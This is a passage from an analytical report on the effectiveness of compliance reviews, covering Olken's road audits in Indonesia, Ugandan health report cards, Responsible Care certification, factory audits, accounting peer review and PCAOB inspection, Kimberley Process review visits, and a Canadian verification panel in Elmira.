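The audits cut missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. If they had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100. When Olken included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points and the statistical evidence was stronger. Neither form of citizen participation had a clear effect on total missing spending.

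Most of the audits took place after the engineers had measured the roads, so the threat of an audit seems to have been what reduced theft. By Olken's figures, an audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

The audits had two weaknesses that bear on any compliance review. First, auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly run tender. These findings were informative, because villages with worse paperwork also tended to have more money missing, but they rarely proved theft, which may help explain why nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared. Second, officials adapted, and an audit against fixed criteria can shift misconduct to areas the criteria leave out. The auditors did not examine who got jobs on the project, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get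 paid work in audited villages than in unaudited ones.

### When citizens made a difference

The invitations brought in about 15 more people per meeting, an increase of roughly 40 percent, and nearly all of them came from outside the village elite. Yet the meetings changed little. The share of meetings at which villages took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, was only 1.5 percentage points higher in villages with comment forms than in control villages.

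Invitations reduced missing spending on wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, but did not reduce missing spending on materials. Olken argues that this is because residents had more to gain from exposing wage theft. A worker whom officials have cheated can get the money back by speaking up, whereas thinner gravel hurts everyone a little, so each resident can leave the complaint to someone else. The invitations also seemed to work less well where more of the workers came from other villages and could not attend, although Olken did not randomise where workers came from.

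Residents' suspicions about their road were somewhat related to inflated prices for materials and almost unrelated to missing wages, yet it was with wages that their presence helped. A personal stake seems to have mattered more than prior knowledge, which qualifies the idea that outside members help most with breaches they can see for themselves.

The results also depended on who handed out the comment forms. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, though the estimate is not always clearly different from zero. When neighbourhood heads, who were close to the project, handed out the same form with the same promise of anonymity, missing spending did not fall. The heads seem to have chosen people who liked the project, because the forms they gave out came back with better ratings even though more money was missing in those villages.

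Audits and citizen participation may also weaken each other's effects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of Olken's experiment, found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit and had no effect in villages with one. Olken had assigned the audits and the participation measures independently, so the comparison is fair, but each combination covers only about 100 villages. If the result is right, residents stopped watching once they expected professionals to do it. Adding lay reviewers to a scheme that already has good auditors would then achieve less than adding them to a scheme without any.

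### Two trials in Uganda

Much of the enthusiasm for citizen monitoring came from a trial in rural Uganda. In *Power to the People* (2006, final version 2009), Björkman and Svensson studied report cards on local health care. Researchers surveyed residents and clinics about the quality of care and used the answers to help communities hold their clinics to account. The trial covered 50 health centres, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*. In the published results, infants weighed more, fewer children under five died and more children received vaccinations.

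In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to replicate the programme as closely as possible on a larger scale. The whole project, dated to 2014–2017 by Innovations for Poverty Action, included 376 health centres, half of which received only parts of the programme. The main comparison is between centres that received all of it and centres that received none. It covers 187 centres and 7,288 nearby households.

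In each treated area, residents received a report card that compared their health centre with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical community meeting and agreed on a plan, while the centre's staff met separately to make their own. Then about 50 residents and four staff members met and wrote an agreement on what each side would do. Organisers returned every six months to check progress.

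After 20 months, residents of the treated areas were not monitoring or pressing the staff any more than residents of the control areas were. They did not use the centres more, their children were no healthier, and child deaths did not fall. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average increase in monitoring. Residents of the treated areas were slightly less likely to think that the community would find out if a health worker made no effort.

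Care improved slightly. An index of treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08. The gains included fewer shortages of important medicines. Because residents applied no extra pressure, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced the staff directly.

Raffler and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of pressure from residents. Residents had no way to punish a bad health worker. They also could not tell whether an empty medicine cupboard was the fault of the staff or of the government, which often failed to deliver supplies. Fewer than 20 percent of households in treated villages had heard of the meetings, but Raffler and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the 100 people at a typical meeting should have been enough to apply pressure. The effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government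 health officials attended, who, unlike the residents, had authority over the staff. But the officials chose whether to attend, so the difference may reflect the kind of place they chose to visit.

The two trials may have had different results because health conditions in Uganda were much worse when Björkman and Svensson ran theirs, about ten years earlier, which left more room for improvement. In the later trial, child mortality fell in the areas where it had been highest at the start. Several similar trials in other countries also fit this pattern, although the comparison rests on a handful of studies that differed in other ways. Chance may also have contributed, since a trial with 50 health centres can easily overstate an effect. The later result deserves more weight as a guide to what report cards and meetings achieve on average, but it does not show that the earlier programme failed.

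### How far citizens can stand in for a mixed panel

None of these trials had a mixed panel review a company. Citizen monitoring and mixed panels share one important feature, that people outside the reviewed organisation help check it. They otherwise differ so much that the weak results from Java and Uganda do not show that mixed panels fail.

The villagers were amateurs, and there were so many of them that each could hope someone else would make the effort. A review team of five nominated experts has less of this problem, because an idle member is easy to notice. Villagers at a meeting also depended mostly on what officials or organisers told them, whereas a review team can ask for documents and inspect a site. In these respects, the trials probably underestimate what a well-run panel could do.

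In other respects, the trials may make mixed-stakeholder review look more effective than it is. Many villagers used the road or the clinic, so they had a stake in an honest answer, while a panel member from a campaign group may never meet the people whom a broken promise would harm. The trials also provide almost no evidence on role conflict, since the reviewers did not include competitors, industry associations or governments with a record of their own to protect.

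The trials are more useful for judging particular features of a panel's design. The comment forms worked only when people close to the project did not choose who received them, which is a reason to keep the reviewed company from choosing panel members. The Ugandan agreements between residents and staff carried no penalty and produced no extra pressure, and a panel that can only make recommendations would likely have the same result. These results do not undermine Ayres and Braithwaite's case for outside groups, because their proposal gives each group full information and the right to go to court, and the villagers had neither.

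A direct test would randomly assign companies to an auditor or a mixed panel, then have a separate team recheck the findings of both. Auditors and panels would need the same access and budget. Otherwise, one might find more breaches only because it had seen more documents.

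## Statistical studies of audit and professional peer review

Until someone runs such a trial, the closest substitutes are existing schemes with enough records to analyse. The US chemical industry, which had relied on self-assessment and industry peer review, made independent certification compulsory from 2005. At about the same time, an independent inspector replaced peer reviewers in checking the accounting firms that audit US listed companies. One of the world's largest factory-auditing companies gave researchers access to its records, so they could compare what different auditors reported about the same factory. The records from these schemes cover thousands of companies over many years. But nobody assigned the reviewers at random, so researchers had to use statistical methods to rule out other explanations, with mixed success.

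### Responsible Care before certification

The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council launched Responsible Care in 1988, a few years after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Chemical companies can stay out of the association, but every member must join the programme and commit itself to continuous improvement in environmental protection, health and safety. At first, members judged their own progress. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers, who verified that a company had suitable management systems but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. (Canada's version of the programme uses panels with members from outside the industry.)

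Members also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), a campaign organisation called the Public Interest Research Group tested that promise in 1992 by telephoning 192 members' plants and asking nine questions. About 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that peer review was not working. The surveys are fair evidence about openness, but they did not measure pollution or safety.

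The effect of membership on pollution is harder to establish, because companies that join may differ from those that do not. A company with a serious pollution problem may join to learn from others, while a clean company may join because it would have to change little. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by predicting whether a company would join from the characteristics of its other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed in Louisiana. Differences in pollution between such plants and similar plants outside the programme should then reflect membership. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between the company's plants.

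Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier draft of the paper, which used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found an average improvement. One possible reason is that membership protected companies from outside pressure, since Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that joining may reduce inspections and discourage boycotts.

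### Emissions and accidents after 2005

Under the new rules, each member company had to have independent accredited firms audit its headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and had to renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions between 1996 and 2010 at 821 plants owned by members and non-members. They found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

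Their difference-in-differences method compares the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years, so that an industry-wide trend is not counted as an effect of certification. The results depended heavily on whether reductions were measured in pounds or percentages. In a draft covering 935 plants, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that average emissions fell from about 190,000 to 120,000 pounds a year at members' plants and from 98,000 to 80,000 at the others. Members cut more pounds, but they also had more to cut, and the typical plant in both groups reduced its emissions by roughly half.

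A fuller analysis in the draft, which controlled for lasting differences between plants, also had mixed results. Certification reduced emissions by an estimated 27,600 pounds a year per plant, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In proportional terms, however, emissions rose by about 5 percent relative to other plants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 12 percent fall to a 26 percent rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. Members did somewhat better in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005, which could mean that certification takes years to work, but the financial crisis may also have affected the two groups of plants differently.

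The results for accidents are even less precise. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, which makes any effect hard to detect. The larger sample in their 2014 paper contained 1,460 plants but only 150 accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. In a given year, a member's plant had a 0.81 percent chance of an accident. The estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.09 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.44 points to a rise of 0.62. This range is consistent with certification halving the accident rate or raising it by three-quarters.

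Li and colleagues suggest that certification had little room to improve safety because companies already have an interest in preventing accidents. They cite an earlier study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who found that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification began. This fits the pollution results for the same period, since an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If this explanation is right, outside checks matter most when keeping a promise mainly benefits people outside the company.

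### Why certificates did not bring cleaner plants

Part of the explanation is probably that the standard did not set any level of emissions. It required members to have a management system for setting goals, checking results and correcting problems, and to demonstrate progress. A plant could therefore choose a modest target, meet it and pass the audit while emitting far more than its neighbours. The auditors may have judged compliance well, but the commitment demanded little. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors measured pollution against a legal limit.

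The programme's design offers other explanations too. Auditors visited only a sample of each company's plants, so many managers may never have met one. Penalties were weak. Vidovic and colleagues cite a 2000 study reporting that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules. By 2002, government regulation covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Non-members had to obey the same laws, so members had less room to outperform them.

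The studies may also underestimate the benefit of certification. The researchers treated every member as certified from 2005, although members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, which would make any effect look smaller. They had no membership records for 2002 to 2004 because, according to Li and colleagues, the association refused to supply them. They also excluded plants whose membership status changed, so the studies would miss any effect certification had by driving out companies that expected to fail. Plants report their own emissions to the government database that the researchers used, so audits that made plants more honest could raise reported emissions while actual emissions fell.

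Findings on ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certificates, are mixed. In the literature that Vidovic and colleagues review, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues (2005) found that certification indicated efforts to improve a management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Companies usually choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, and those that were already improving may have been more likely to seek one. Responsible Care required every member to obtain a certificate, so its results are a better guide to what happens when a scheme requires all participants to be audited.

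The American Chemistry Council still relies on these audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2 percent increase in these pollutants since 2017, alongside a 14 percent rise in the number of plants reporting them. Neither figure can show what the audits achieved, because neither is compared with results from plants outside the programme.

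### What factory auditors report

The Responsible Care studies measured companies' behaviour and did not test whether the auditors reported accurately. Research on factory audits helps answer that question. Many brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on wages, working hours and safety, and hire outside firms to check. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard.

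*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 audits that a single company conducted between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries, mostly makers of clothing, accessories, electronics and toys. For each audit, the researchers counted violations from a list of yes-or-no items, such as blocked exits or pay below the minimum wage. They left out subjects that auditors interpreted differently from country to country, such as the right to organise.

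Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. This prevented a consistently dangerous factory from distorting the results because it tended to get a certain kind of auditor. The researchers also controlled for the number of previous audits, whether the visit was a surprise, and the number of auditors.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand paid, as one would expect if payment creates a conflict of interest. Some other explanations are less likely because the same company conducted the audits in both cases, and brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Interviewees also said that a supplier's record did not influence who paid. The result suggests that payment can affect findings even when the supplier did not ask for the audit. But the researchers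 did not assign payment at random, and suppliers who knew they would have to pay may have prepared more carefully.

Teams also reported fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look again at the problems they already know, and may grow too friendly with the managers. Teams with longer-serving members, however, reported more violations, although each additional year added less than the one before. In teams with nobody over 30, an extra year of service by the longest-serving member was initially associated with about 6 percent more reported violations. Teams with more training in auditing skills also reported more. A scheme can apply both findings by keeping experienced auditors but sending them to different factories, although this loses some local knowledge.

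All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams that included women. In interviews, managers of auditing firms said that factory workers were mostly women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, while male factory managers sometimes found it hard to open up to women. This gives some support to the idea that reviewers from different backgrounds find different things. It does not show that reviewers from different constituencies would do the same, since all of these auditors worked for one company and had the same instructions.

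The study's main weakness is the lack of a backcheck. Short and colleagues knew what the auditors reported but had no independent record of factory conditions. A team that reports more violations may be more thorough, or it may count trivial faults that another team would sensibly ignore. The backchecks in Gujarat make thoroughness a more plausible explanation for the effect of payment, but they don't show whether it explains the effects of experience or gender. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a factual checklist produces the same answers whoever fills it in.

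### Accounting firms as one another's reviewers

Accounting is the closest available case of peer review and independent inspection applied to the same companies. The companies under review were audit firms, whose clients hired them to check financial statements. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the profession's US association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a system of self-regulation. Firms that audited companies listed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) eventually had to undergo a peer review every three years. Firms without such clients could join voluntarily. The programme had about 1,200 member firms, according to its overseer, the Public Oversight Board (2002).

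A firm could choose a team appointed by the AICPA, a private association of accounting firms, or another firm as its reviewer, and most chose another firm. Two firms could not review each other, and *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found no cases of this. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of the firm's working papers to see whether its quality controls were well designed and whether staff followed them. They did not repeat the firm's audits, so a firm with tidy paperwork and well-rehearsed staff could conceal poor work.

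Reviewers published one of four opinions. A clean opinion meant they had found no significant weakness. An unmodified opinion could also list weaknesses that were significant but not serious. Serious weaknesses led to a modified opinion, and very serious ones led to an adverse opinion. In one adverse opinion, the reviewers reported that five of the six audits they examined were substandard.

Critics thought the reviewers were too friendly. The oversight board acknowledged in 2002 that many of them saw the system as "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". If reviewers were only trading favors, their opinions would contain little useful information, and well-informed clients would ignore them. Hilary and Lennox tested this with 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. They counted how many SEC-listed clients each reviewed firm gained and lost in the twelve months after the opinion on it appeared,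 excluding cases in which the firm had resigned.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

Audit firms gained clients after clean peer review opinions and lost them after bad ones. Hilary and Lennox found this pattern even after controlling for firm size, pending lawsuits and earlier changes in the firm's client list. In the raw counts, firms with a clean opinion were half as likely to have a net loss of clients as firms with minor weaknesses, but no more likely to have a net gain.

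Hilary and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that clients were already leaving bad firms and that the opinion merely confirmed what they knew. First, opinions had no significant link with the clients a firm gained or lost in the twelve months before they appeared. Second, clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as faults in a firm's internal controls. The second test is less secure than the first because the researchers themselves judged which weaknesses clients could see.

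The opinions were also somewhat related to the quality of the firms' work. The SEC had taken enforcement action over misleading accounts at clients of 33 of the 1,001 firms. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to be among the 33, and firms with many listed weaknesses were more likely. The misleading accounts predated the opinions, so some reviewers may have known of the trouble. Even so, the result is evidence that peer review was more than a formality.

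### Which peers were lenient

The opinions were informative on average, but they may still have been biased. Only 41 of the 1,001 were modified or adverse, and nobody knows how many serious weaknesses the reviewers missed. Hilary and Lennox did find that an opinion's severity depended partly on who gave it.

When one firm reviewed another, the opinion tended to be harsher if the two competed. Hilary and Lennox counted firms as competitors if both were national or if they were within a certain distance of each other. The effect was about twice as large when that distance was 50 miles as when it was 150, as one would expect if competition were the cause. This is rare statistical evidence of a role conflict, but it has two possible explanations. Non-competing reviewers, who had nothing to gain, may have been too lenient, or competitors may have exaggerated faults to win business. Hilary and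 Lennox lean towards the first explanation and warn that clean opinions from non-competitors may have misled some clients. No reviewed firm told the AICPA that it disagreed with its review, which counts somewhat against exaggeration, although a firm might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to its faults.

Since firms could choose their reviewers, a weak firm could improve its chances of a favourable opinion by picking a reviewer from another city. The data cannot show how many did so. Teams appointed by the AICPA were also more likely to give unfavourable opinions, perhaps because reviewers whom the firm did not choose felt freer to criticise. But these teams conducted only 14 reviews, far too few to support a conclusion. Firms that reviewed others received better opinions themselves. They may have been better firms, or reviewers may have been more lenient with fellow reviewers.

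### From peers to independent inspectors

After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Its inspections replaced peer review for those firms from 2004, while firms with only private clients stayed under peer review. LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (2016) notes that people often see government inspectors as more independent than peer reviewers but less skilled in accounting.

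Lennox and Pittman (2010) show that the PCAOB, whose inspectors replaced the peer reviewers, relied on peer review reports to identify lower-quality firms in its first round of inspections. This supports Hilary and Lennox's view that the reports were informative, in this case to an independent body. It also suggests a practical division of labour, in which peers review every firm and a smaller independent body concentrates on the doubtful ones. The arrangement did not last by itself, as Lennox and Pittman report that many firms left the peer review programme after the new inspections began. Leaving may have been a sensible way to avoid paying for two reviews, but it removed a source of information that clients had used.

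An independent inspector can be stricter than a peer reviewer and still give the public less information. Peer reviewers published an overall grade along with the weaknesses in a firm's quality controls. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, by contrast, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of those controls out of the public report if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. This gives the firm a good reason to fix them and may well improve audits more than publicity would, but a client comparing two firms cannot tell which one had serious problems last year.

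Like the peer reviewers, the new inspectors interviewed staff and inspected documents, and firms had advance notice, so Hilary and Lennox considered it an open question whether the inspectors would detect more. A simple comparison of audit quality before and after 2004 cannot answer this question, because the same law also separated auditing from consulting, and the scandals that led to it had made clients, investors and accounting firms more cautious.

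## The record of panels mixing government, industry and civil society

Most of what is known about mixed panels comes from case records: minutes, review reports, campaigners' investigations and newspaper stories. These records can show that a panel overlooked something another investigator found, or that a scheme ignored a clear finding, but not how often either happens, because people write about disputes much more than about uneventful visits. They also rarely show what an auditor would have found in the same place, and many of the people who wrote them were on one side of the dispute.

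The Kimberley Process has one of the longest records, but it reviews countries rather than companies. Canada's version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer precedent for checking company commitments, because its panels visited companies and published their reports. Two other schemes, one covering security forces at mines and oilfields and the other workplace safety in the United States, use more limited forms of mixed review.

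### What the Kimberley visits found

The Kimberley Process began without routine reviews. *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010) reports that the founding agreement allowed monitoring only in cases of "significant non compliance", a term nobody defined. Some governments had resisted any outside scrutiny, and Russia treated its diamond production figures as a state secret. Members agreed to peer review in October 2003. Three years later, review teams had made more than 30 visits, and only Croatia, Indonesia and Venezuela had not invited a team.

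That count comes from Partnership Africa Canada's *Killing Kimberley?* (2006), a critical report by one of the campaign groups that took part in the scheme. Smillie, a former insider, edited the series it appeared in, so the report and his own account are not independent. Still, both describe successes as well as failures.

The clearest success was in the Republic of Congo, which in 2004 seemed to be exporting far more diamonds than it mined or imported. Canada, which held the chair that year, persuaded the Congolese president to accept a review. The review team surveyed the mining areas from the air in May and concluded that neither local production nor official imports could explain the exports. In July the chair removed the country from the list of members, so other members could no longer accept its rough diamonds. The Republic of Congo rejoined in November 2007, after another review.

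Other visits were much weaker. Smillie gives three of the worst examples:

- A team visited Ghana in December 2005 and took about a year to produce its report. By then, United Nations experts had reported that up to $23 million of conflict diamonds a year were leaving Côte d'Ivoire, many of them through Ghana. The Kimberley team had missed this trade entirely.
- A team of nine went to Guinea, spent less than two hours outside the capital and needed more than a year to finish its report.
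- Venezuela's government controlled the whole programme of a visit in 2008. It kept civil society off the team and never let the reviewers near the areas where people mined and traded diamonds.

Venezuela had stopped issuing Kimberley certificates in 2005, although mining continued. A month after the visit, it suspended itself and promised to halt diamond production and trade for at least two years. The other members accepted this, but, according to Smillie, the mining and smuggling carried on.

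These examples show that a mixed team offers little assurance if the host can choose what it sees, but not that most visits were this poor. Smillie considers the system adequate when it works well, but says the usual three-day visit at the time was sometimes too short to understand a country's diamond industry.

### Investigations outside the review teams

Campaign groups found some of the most serious problems through their own investigations. In May 2005, Partnership Africa Canada reported that Brazil's diamond controls were not working. Brazil's government denied this and denounced the group at that year's plenary meeting. In February 2006, Brazilian police arrested several people named in the report, along with the author of the government's rebuttal. Brazil then reviewed its own records and found that 49 of the 147 Kimberley certificates it had issued were fraudulent. It apologised to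 Partnership Africa Canada in June, the same month that a Kimberley team finally visited.

The case supports Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that outside groups need their own information. Partnership Africa Canada could investigate without an invitation and publish without anyone's consent, whereas a Kimberley team could do neither. The organization's seat in the scheme gave it a place to raise the findings, but the seat alone would have achieved little.

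Correct findings also did not guarantee action. In 2004, Partnership Africa Canada and another campaign group, Global Witness, recommended that the United States improve its diamond statistics, make random checks on shipments and audit traders. A Kimberley team recommended the same things in June 2005, apparently without effect. In September 2006, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published several similar recommendations. Within days, the State Department and the US diamond industry announced that they were acting on them.

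Here the mixed panel and the government auditor largely agreed on what was wrong, but only the auditor's report got a quick response. One likely reason is that the auditor reported publicly to a legislature with power over the agencies concerned. The timing may also have helped, since Hollywood was about to release *Blood Diamond*, a film about the trade the Kimberley Process was meant to stop.

### The disputed review of 2006

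The scheme reviewed its own rules in 2006 through a working group of governments, industry and campaigners. The group's June draft contained 80 recommendations, including tighter controls within countries, professional handling of trade statistics and possibly a small permanent secretariat. Every member of the group had to agree to the final text, and Partnership Africa Canada complained that governments used this requirement to weaken the draft. For example, a proposal to seize illegal shipments became an encouragement to "revisit" the relevant procedures and penalties, and a proposal to use the public website to name countries with minor breaches was dropped.

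Industry also objected to some disclosure. The World Diamond Council opposed publishing even one line of production and trade figures for each country, arguing that the data were still unreliable. The United States backed the Council, but Partnership Africa Canada blamed governments for most of the resistance. It suggested that they wanted to avoid new costs and disliked criticising themselves, though it acknowledged that it was speculating.

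The plenary in November accepted all 43 recommendations in the final review and reached consensus on matters that had divided the working group. It also gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls and required outside experts to oversee any exports in the meantime. Afterwards, Partnership Africa Canada added a new introduction to its report, admitting that much of its pessimism had been misplaced and suggesting that the report might have influenced the meeting.

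The draft can therefore fairly be called "watered down", but the phrase is misleading as a summary of the whole episode. Consensus let individual governments weaken proposals in private, but the plenary still acted once the Ghana findings and the scheme's weaknesses were public.

### Marange

Of the contested cases, the one in Zimbabwe did the most damage to the scheme's reputation. In 2008, police in Dubai and India arrested people carrying large quantities of smuggled Zimbabwean diamonds. Zimbabwe's armed forces used killings and other abuses to suppress a rush of illegal miners in the Marange diamond fields.

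After months of argument, a review mission visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Its team included a representative of the World Diamond Council. According to Smillie, its findings were clear but its recommendations were vague. The members then argued over what to do, and the main result was the appointment of a monitor whose instructions left out nearly all the disputed subjects. South Africa and other neighbours supported Zimbabwe, which remained a member and was not censured.

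Because the scheme needed consensus, those allies were enough to prevent a penalty. Smillie proposed letting a 75 percent majority decide on suspensions when consensus failed. He also wanted monitors to be independent and all review reports to be published.

Confidentiality made the dispute worse and appears to have divided the industry too. In December 2009 Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond trader who had helped design the Kimberley Process, wrote to the World Diamond Council, which had taken part in the mission. He accused the council of withholding what it knew about abuses at Marange, including from the diamond trade. He also objected that Marange diamonds had reached the cutting centres with valid Kimberley certificates.

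The standard itself was a deeper problem. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as only those that finance rebel movements, so violence by a government's own army falls outside the definition. Smillie argued that the agreement's preamble mentions human rights and that consumers understand the certificate as a promise about them. Governments that read the definition narrowly could reply that the killings were not a breach. The review team could not settle this disagreement about what members had promised, even though it could establish what happened at Marange.

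In November 2011 the members agreed to allow exports from Marange. Global Witness, which had helped start the campaign against conflict diamonds, left the scheme the following month. Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada had until then provided much of the civil society membership of review teams, so the scheme lost experience as well as credibility.

### Reform and the industry's defence

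The members revised the rules for peer review again in 2019, adopting new provisions on annual reports, visits and missions, but they could not agree to extend the definition of conflict diamonds. Benson (2022) reports in *A work in progress* that they seemed close to a deal in the final session until a single objection blocked it. He writes for the World Diamond Council, whose president told the 2022 plenary that the old definition was "no longer acceptable". Benson concludes that the scheme has been much better at changing its procedures than its mission.

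Benson's defence of the visits is stronger than the argument that confidentiality permits frank debate. He writes that many countries welcome reviewers because a visit can help them improve their controls. When a country's supply chain was under threat, the situation usually improved after experts designed a programme for it, sometimes over several visits. Countries generally went along with unwelcome recommendations because they would otherwise lose access to the legal diamond trade.

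The Republic of Congo's return and the plenary's action on Ghana both fit this account. But Benson does not name the countries that improved, and outsiders cannot check his claim because the reports are confidential. The threat of losing market access also works only if the other governments are willing to carry it out, and in Zimbabwe's case they were not.

Trade figures offer some indirect support for the scheme. Official diamond exports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from $331 million in 1995 to $895 million in 2005, and Sierra Leone's rose from almost nothing to $142 million in about five years. Partnership Africa Canada credits the Kimberley Process with bringing much of this trade into the open. But Sierra Leone's war ended before the scheme took effect, which must also explain part of the increase, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the review visits.

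The visits seem to have deteriorated. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a recent critique that the Belgian research institute published with several campaign groups, describes reviews as increasingly infrequent and shallow, with little follow-up. It attributes this partly to governments reviewing one another on technical subjects without independent specialists. It also reports intimidation of civil society, including within the scheme. These judgements come from committed critics who give no count of recent visits, but they agree with Smillie's complaints from more than a decade earlier.

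Kimberley Process review teams do not audit mining companies or diamond traders, so the scheme has little independent evidence about the businesses whose stones it certifies. Its record is useful for judging how consensus, secrecy and control by the host affect a panel, but less useful for predicting how a panel would perform inside a single company, which has no army or neighbouring governments to protect it.

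### A Canadian panel at work

Until 2025, the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada sent a verification team to each member company every three years. Each team included industry experts, a representative of the general public and one or more residents of communities near the plants. The public representative usually came from the association's own advisory panel. Governments had no regular seat, so the teams rarely included all three of government, industry and civil society. The association wrote the review procedure with outsiders, including several critics of the industry.

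The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Verification Report* (2025) on CCC Sulphur Products describes the work of one such team. The company employs 24 people at a sulphuric acid plant in Elmira, Ontario. Three reviewers visited for two days in September 2025: Kris Lee for the public, Alain Cyr for industry and Dan Holt for the local community. They toured the site, interviewed managers and workers, spoke to the fire chief and had dinner with the company's community advisory panel. Their checklist was very long for three people to cover in two days, with 157 requirements and 28 further expectations.

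The team found nothing that required action. It suggested four improvements, on planning for a new chief executive contact, following up the advisory panel's suggestions, inspecting the site and tracking incident reports. Some of these came from noticing vegetation and cracks in an area of stairs and berms (raised banks, which chemical plants often use to contain spills). The reviewers also thought staff had taken too long to enter the status of an incident review in the company's system.

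The reviewers also checked what had happened since the previous visit. In 2022, a team had made four suggestions for reviving the community advisory panel. The 2025 team found that the panel had discussed them at length in October 2022, but found no further action in the minutes of an April 2023 meeting. Kimberley teams are supposed to follow up in the same way, but anyone can check in the Canadian report whether the reviewers did.

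The report concludes that the industry's ethical principles guide the company's decisions and that the company's management system can correct its own faults. But a disclaimer at the front describes the report as advice to the company, based on the information available to the team, which the company may act on "as it sees fit". Anyone else who relies on the report does so at their own risk. Yet one stated purpose of the review is to make Responsible Care more credible to outsiders, which is difficult if they cannot safely rely on the result. Legal caution probably explains much of the wording, and professional auditors often limit their liability too.

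The team's independence was also limited. Holt sat on the company's community advisory panel, and the report lists him as both an outside stakeholder and a reviewer. The team praised the company for four "successful practices", one of which was keeping such experienced and passionate members on the advisory panel. Since 2018, the company's president had also been on the board of the association that convened the team.

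None of this shows that the reviewers went easy on the company. A member of the company's advisory panel knows its history and may notice a broken promise sooner. Holt had also shown at another plant in the same town that he was willing to vote against a company.

### The Elmira dispute

Chemtura's chemical plant in Elmira had a long history of groundwater contamination. Holt was on the Responsible Care team that began reviewing the company in July 2011. He also chaired a public advisory committee that the local council had appointed to monitor the plant.

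In December 2012, Holt told the council that Chemtura had failed. The company replied that it was still waiting for a final decision from the industry association and accused him of breaching confidentiality, according to Observer Xtra's *Chemtura, CPAC chair at odds over Responsible Care designation* (2012). Holt answered that the team members had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement and that he owed residents truthful information. He had understood the team's decision at the end of its December meeting to be final.

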